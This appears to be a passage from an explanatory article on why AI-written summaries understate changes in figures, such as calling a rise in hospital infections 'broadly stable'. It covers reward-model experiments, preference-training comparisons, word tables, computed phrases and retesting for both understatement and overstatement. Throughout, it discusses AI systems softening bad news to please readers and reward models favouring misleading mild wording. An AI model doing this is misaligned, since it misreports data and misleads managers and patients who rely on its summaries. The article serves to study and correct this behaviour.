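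In one case, a rewarded phrase didn't spread. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied "rather than", which was about seven times as common in language-technology papers in 2026 as in 2019. They had four reward models score sentences from papers with and without the clause that began with "rather than". Deleting the clause also shortened the sentence, so they made a third version with a neutral clause of about the same length. The reward models favoured the phrase.

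The researchers then looked for it in papers written by Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. For papers based on titles and abstracts from 2026, the rates were:

| Stage of training | Uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 0.44 |
| After training on preferences | 0.22 |
| Final model | 0.21 |

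Preference training didn't make the phrase more common. Its rate appeared to fall, but there were only about 20 uses at each stage, so the fall may be due to chance. The phrase was much more common in papers by recent commercial models. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the developers' preference data are responsible, but they could not compare stages of training for those models. Finding that a reward model favours "broadly stable" would therefore not show that preference training caused a particular system to use it.

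### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

The missing experiment would give reward models summaries of the same source that differ only in the phrase describing the change. Each source would be a short table showing infections rising from 40 to 41, 46 or 62, and the summaries would describe the rise as "broadly stable", "rose slightly" or "rose sharply". Under the word table for the invented hospital, exactly one phrase fits each rise, so each phrase would be correct for one source and incorrect for the other two.

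As in the test that swaps the two periods, the experiment also needs measures for which a rise is good news, such as vaccinations. If the same word table applies to both measures, the highest-scoring phrase would reveal what a reward model favours:

| What the reward model favours | Infections, 40 to 62 | Vaccinations, 40 to 62 | Infections, 40 to 41 | Vaccinations, 40 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
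| Accuracy | Rose sharply | Rose sharply | Broadly stable | Broadly stable |
| Mild wording | Broadly stable | Broadly stable | Broadly stable | Broadly stable |
| Good news | Broadly stable | Rose sharply | Broadly stable | Rose sharply |
| Dramatic wording | Rose sharply | Rose sharply | Rose sharply | Rose sharply |

Real results would probably be mixed. A reward model might generally favour accuracy but mark down "rose sharply" less for vaccinations than for infections. The tester should therefore look at the gaps between scores as well as which wording scores highest. Raw gaps aren't comparable between reward models, because each has its own scale. For the same set of words, the average scores of Christian and colleagues' ten models ranged from about −30 to 17. Dividing each gap by the spread of that model's scores would make the gaps easier to compare.

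One group of people should judge the same pairs with the table in front of them, to show which wording careful readers prefer. A second group should judge the pairs without the table. If only the second group prefers "broadly stable" for the large rise, the problem is that judges do not check the figures, and developers could address it by changing how they collect preferences. If both groups prefer it, people like the calmer wording even when they can see that it is wrong.

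The tester should also check whether the reward models use the table. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that cutting the question from a mathematics problem changed the scores of solutions relatively little, while changing the numbers in the question had the largest effect. Scores can therefore change when numbers in an answer conflict with those in the question, but "Infections were broadly stable" contains no number that could conflict. The tester could score every summary with and without the figures "62 compared with 40", and again with the table removed from the request. If removing the table hardly changes the scores, the reward model is scoring only the style of the sentence.

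Some controls from Zamaraeva and colleagues' experiment would be useful here, such as matching the length of the alternatives. The tester should also choose phrases that are about equally common in ordinary writing, since reward models may favour familiar words. Zamaraeva and colleagues also planned to hold the sentiment of their sentences fixed, but that would be a mistake here. "Stable" sounds better than "rose sharply" in a sentence about infections, and this experiment is meant to measure that difference.

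If a reward model's true rate of choosing the softened wording were 60%, a tester would need about 200 documents to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even split. If the rate were 55%, the tester would need about 780. Both are practical because reward models are cheap to run. Human judgements cost more, so a test that relies on them might have to use a smaller sample.

### Separating training from other causes

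Even a clear result would apply only to the first two steps. To test the third, a researcher would have to compare the same language model before and after preference training, as Zamaraeva and colleagues did with Tülu 3. Both versions would summarise the same documents, and the researcher would count the understatements and overstatements in each version's summaries.

If understatement is already common before preference training, the model probably learned it from its training text. Human-written reports often use mild stock phrases, and radiologists, for example, report stable findings far more often than worsening ones. If understatement becomes more common after preference training, the reward may be the cause, particularly if the reward model used in that training also scored the softened wording higher.

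Calculation errors could confuse this comparison, because training may change how well a model does arithmetic. Giving each copy the calculated percentage in some trials would help separate training's effect on arithmetic from its effect on wording.

The reward model can also be tested without further training. The tester has the earlier copy write several summaries of each document and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose 20% of the copy's summaries are softened. If the tester chose at random from four, 20% of the kept summaries would be softened. If a softened summary always scored higher than an accurate one, the share would rise to 59%, the probability that at least one of the four is softened. If the share rose with the number of summaries per document, that would show that the reward model favours softening in summaries the copy itself writes. This would be better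 evidence than scores for sentences a researcher has edited.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making an unwanted behaviour more common. In the earlier example, this penalty would be 0.4, equal to the advantage that softened wording had, and it would keep the share of softened summaries at 20% instead of letting it rise to 65%. They have not tested the penalty in training, and it would need a reliable way to detect understatement. It also would not reduce the original 20%, so a developer whose model learned mild wording from human reports would need a larger penalty or a different remedy.

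## Keeping the wording to the numbers

Most people who ask for a summary can't retrain the model, but they can restrict how it describes a change. From loosest to strictest, they can ask for the before and after values beside every word that describes a change, put a table of words to use in the instructions, have a program choose the phrase, or ban words that describe change.

### Both values beside the word

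The loosest rule is a single instruction, such as "Whenever you describe a change, give the earlier and later values in the same sentence." "Infections rose sharply" then becomes "Infections rose sharply, from 40 to 62", which is four words longer. The rule needs no upkeep, but it adds about 80 words to a summary of 20 changes, and readers may start to skim. A model can also still write "broadly stable, at 62 compared with 40", although the values give readers a chance to notice the mismatch.

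Research on words for probability suggests that including figures helps. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, uses a fixed scale on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had people read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probabilities they conveyed. The estimates differed significantly from the scale, even when people could look it up. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought the estimates closer to the scale.

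*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) extended the research to 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and the printed ranges again helped. So a reader can take a correctly worded claim to be weaker than the writer meant. These experiments tested words for certainty, so they apply to words for change only by analogy, but they suggest that a hospital shouldn't print its word table on the last page and expect readers to use it.

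### A word table in the instructions

A word table can go straight into the prompt, with an instruction like this:

> Describe each change with a phrase whose range in the table includes it, and give both values. If a value is missing or either count is below 20, give the figures without a change word.

The limit of 20 is only an example, and the people who set the other thresholds should choose it too.

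The table lengthens the prompt but not the summary. Summaries will repeat the same few phrases, which suits a quarterly report better than a magazine article. The main drawback is upkeep. A hospital that tracks 30 measures needs 30 thresholds, and someone has to revise them when a ward closes or the counting method changes.

The model can still get the wording wrong, because it has to find the figures, calculate the change and pick the right row. It may also fail to follow clear instructions. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the original level of certainty, about 40% of the rewrites still changed it. A table with numerical ranges is more definite than that instruction and may work better, but whoever writes the table should audit the results.

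### A phrase computed in code

A program can apply the table instead. It takes the two values, calculates the log ratio, looks up the phrase and gives the model finished text, such as "rose sharply, from 40 to 62". The model writes the rest of the sentence, and a simple text search can then confirm that the model kept that text intact.

*AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to existing articles. Its tool replaces phrases about data with short pieces of code in Fluid, a programming language that tracks which data produced each result. When a reader hovers over a phrase, the web page highlights the figures it is based on. If the figures change, so does the phrase. In one example, "does not further improve" becomes "further improves" when the results in the table are different.

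The tool works in four steps:

1. One language-model agent marks phrases that a program could compute from the data, such as "the lowest" or "growing".
2. A second agent writes code for a phrase that the author selects.
3. The tool runs the code and compares the result with the original phrase. If they don't match, the agent gets an error message and tries again, up to a set number of times.
4. The author checks the highlighted figures and accepts or rejects the code. If the code still produces a different phrase, the author can adopt the new phrase, since the original claim may have been wrong.

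The researchers used GPT-4o to test the second agent on descriptions of tables from scientific papers. It wrote correct code 74.9% of the time when it could see the phrase it had to reproduce, and 57.1% when it couldn't. It succeeded on 97% of maximums and minimums, 77.3% of simple look-ups and just over 68% of comparisons, which include trend words such as "growing", but on only 20% of differences between values and no rankings. GPT-4o is several generations old, so a current model would probably do better.

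Code can also produce the right phrase by luck. Piscitelli and colleagues changed the numbers in the tables and checked whether the code still gave the right answers. The code made at least one mistake in 121 of 300 test runs, though 42 of those runs eventually succeeded. In one case, it looked up the running time of the wrong program, an error they would not have caught with the original table. A hospital could run the same test by changing its infection counts and checking whether the wording changes with them.

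The tool's vocabulary is a bigger limitation for preventing understatement. Its function for trends can return only "growing", "shrinking" or "unchanging", and it returns "unchanging" only when the two values are exactly equal. The researchers have not yet studied phrases like "slightly better", "significantly higher" and "sharply declining", which they expect to be difficult because their meaning is subjective and depends on context. They also haven't studied "around 50%" or "between 30 and 40%", though they see no particular reason to expect these to be difficult. In their main example, the code computes the word "better", but the "significantly" before it is ordinary text that would stay even if the two scores were almost the same.

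A word table fills this gap because people have already agreed on what "slightly" and "sharply" may mean. For the invented hospital's counts, the two approaches would give:

| Earlier and later count | Three-word function | Function that uses the word table |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | "Unchanging" | "Unchanged" |
| 40 and 41 | "Growing" | "Little changed" |
| 40 and 62 | "Growing" | "Rose sharply" |
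| 62 and 40 | "Shrinking" | "Fell sharply" |
| 9 and 12 | "Growing" | Both counts, no change word |

Computed phrases add little length but can sound stiff, and they need the most upkeep. Someone has to write and test the code, maintain the thresholds and supply the figures in machine-readable form. A model that extracts the figures from a long report can still pick the wrong ones. It can also weaken a correct phrase in the next clause, as in "Infections rose sharply, from 40 to 62, but remain well under control."

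### No change words at all

The strictest rule allows only figures, as in "Infections: 62 (previous quarter: 40)." This is short, needs no thresholds and can't contain a word that misstates the change. But readers have to do the arithmetic and decide for themselves what matters. In a list of 30 such pairs, a wait that is five minutes longer looks as important as a doubling of vacancies. The choice of measure can still mislead, since "Posts filled: 94% (previous quarter: 97%)" hides the fact that vacancies doubled from 3% to 6%.

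Bare figures work best for small counts, rare serious events and readers who know the measures well. Computed phrases are probably worth setting up for a quarterly report. For a single summary, asking for both values gives much of the benefit with almost no work.

### When another model reads the summary

A summary may be passed to another model, such as one that combines ward reports into a report on the whole hospital. If a ward's summary contains only "broadly stable", the second model can't recover the figures. If it contains figures that contradict the words, the second model has to choose between them.

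Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, tested this choice with artificial data. They generated series of 16 risk readings between 0 and 1 and paired each series with a verbal summary that contradicted it and contained no readings. For example, the readings might end near 0.9 while the text described a risk that had stayed low. The model had to predict whether the next reading would be above or below 0.5.

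All seven models were small and open. Alibaba's Qwen3 models relied more on the numbers, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B relied more on the text, and Google's Gemma 2 9B was the most balanced. Llama and Mistral were also slightly less accurate when they had only numbers, which may partly explain why they relied more on the text. Nearly all the models gave more weight to whichever source came last, and position mattered more for text than for numbers.

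The researchers made the text correct in half of these cases and the numbers correct in the other half, and nothing in the prompt showed which was correct. The scores therefore measure a model's preference between text and numbers more than its skill. In a hospital report, the words are supposed to describe the figures, so following the figures is usually the better choice.

In another experiment, one source came with a sign that it was unreliable, such as a note that the text came from partly corrupted data. Most models relied less on this clue than on timestamps showing which source was newer. A general warning that "wording is approximate" may therefore do little to protect a summary's later readers.

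In the second, the models received accurate observations and a wrong forecast from an outside tool. This produced the worst results. Qwen3 and Gemma often scored close to zero when the observations came before the forecast. A model might accept a wrong phrase from a program in the same way, even when it also has the correct figures. If the program has mixed up the two quarters, the model may write "fell sharply" for infections that rose. Carletti and colleagues didn't use real data. They also didn't test any model with more than 14 billion parameters, and larger models may handle such conflicts better.

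### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models' behaviour that bear on misleading wording. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of OpenAI's rules in October 2026, organised around five values that include "honesty and transparency" and "care". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Calling a rise from 40 to 62 "broadly stable" to please a manager would break that rule.

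The new Model Spec has less guidance on tact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the old one overall, but noted that OpenAI had removed guidance on kindness along with other material it classed as style. Mowshowitz considers this a mistake. The review also quotes a passage that warns models against seeking immediate approval and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model makes that kind of decision when it softens a test result because it predicts that the patient would rather not know.

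Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) rules out white lies, as well as false impressions that Claude intentionally creates with technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may choose what to emphasise and may put things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead. This standard is stricter than ordinary good manners. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, describes a personal rule against lying with only a few exceptions, but accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely.

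These rules support a request for exact wording but can't replace a word table. A model that writes "broadly stable" because it misread a column didn't intend to deceive anyone, but the reader is just as misinformed. The rules are also too general to determine whether "stable" can describe a rise of 10% or only 5%. As Constantin reports, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules.

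### A kind letter about a worse result

Tact is hardest when the reader is also the person the bad news is about. Suppose a patient with a lung disease could blow out 2.0 litres of air in one second last year and 1.5 litres this year. A repeat test gave the same result, and the clinic's word table reserves "slightly" for falls of less than 10%. The doctor has kept an appointment free on Thursday. A model asked for a gentle letter might write:

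> Your breathing test was slightly lower than last year. Please try not to worry. Dr Shah will see you on Thursday.

The fall was 25%, so "slightly" understates it, and "try not to worry" gives reassurance that nothing in the record supports. A better letter would be:

> We're sorry to tell you that your breathing test result is clearly worse than last year. You could blow out 2.0 litres of air in one second then, and 1.5 litres now, a quarter less. We repeated the test and got the same result. This may be worrying to read, so Dr Shah has kept time for you on Thursday to explain what it means and discuss what to do next. You're welcome to bring someone with you.

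The apology, the plain language and the appointment make the letter kind without changing the size of the fall. The letter also avoids comforting claims that the record doesn't support, such as "this is nothing you did" or "treatment will help". Unsupported speculation was the most common error in Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues' study of psychiatrists' notes. A checker can test a letter like this by removing the sympathetic sentences and auditing what is left.

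### Overcorrection and retesting

The instruction "Never minimise bad news" can lead the model to exaggerate. It might describe the hospital's rise from 9 falls to 12 as "Falls jumped by a third", although these counts are too small to show a change in risk. It might describe a 5-minute increase in waiting time as "Emergency waits continue to worsen". If every quarterly summary is alarming, the manager may stop paying attention and miss a sharp rise in infections. A better instruction covers both errors, for example "Do not make a change sound smaller or larger than the table allows."

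A retest therefore has to count both errors too. For the system in the earlier invented audit of 200 change words, two attempts to fix the problem might give these results:

| Instructions | Understated | Overstated | Error rate | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 12 | 21% | 9 points towards understatement |
| "Never minimise bad news" | 8 | 36 | 22% | 14 points towards overstatement |
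| Word table that covers both errors | 9 | 7 | 8% | 1 point towards understatement |

"Never minimise bad news" led to the fewest understatements but slightly more errors overall than the original instructions, with the errors shifting from understatement to overstatement. A tester who counted only understatements would miss this and choose it.

The test documents need many small changes and noisy counts. A sample of large changes gives the model few chances to exaggerate, so the second set of instructions would look much better than it is. The tester should also set some documents aside while adjusting the instructions, because wording tuned to one set of reports may not work on others.

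The new summaries might also contain fewer errors because they include fewer changes. If the old summaries covered 90% of the changes that matter and the new ones cover 60%, part of the improvement comes from leaving changes out. Counting omitted changes would reveal this.

A test that finds no understatements doesn't prove that the system makes none. If a system understated 1.5% of changes, a tester who checked 200 independent change words would find no understatements about 5% of the time, since 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. As a rule of thumb, after *n* checks without an error, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the tester would need about 600 change words without an error, and more if many come from the same documents.

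### The hospital summary, corrected

The manager's summary can keep to the word table in three sentences:

> Infections caught in hospital rose sharply, from 40 to 62, and staff vacancies doubled, from 3.0% to 6.0% of posts. The median emergency wait changed little, from 182 to 187 minutes. Recorded falls rose from 9 to 12, too few to show whether the risk of falling changed.

This version has 50 words and the original had 16. Most of the extra words are figures, and the rest mainly explain why the falls have no change word. This version puts the two large changes first, while the original opened with "broadly stable". "Rose sharply" describes the number of infections the hospital recorded. A manager planning for the next quarter might also want to know that the underlying risk could have risen by as little as 4% or could have more than doubled. Adding that would take a fourth sentence.
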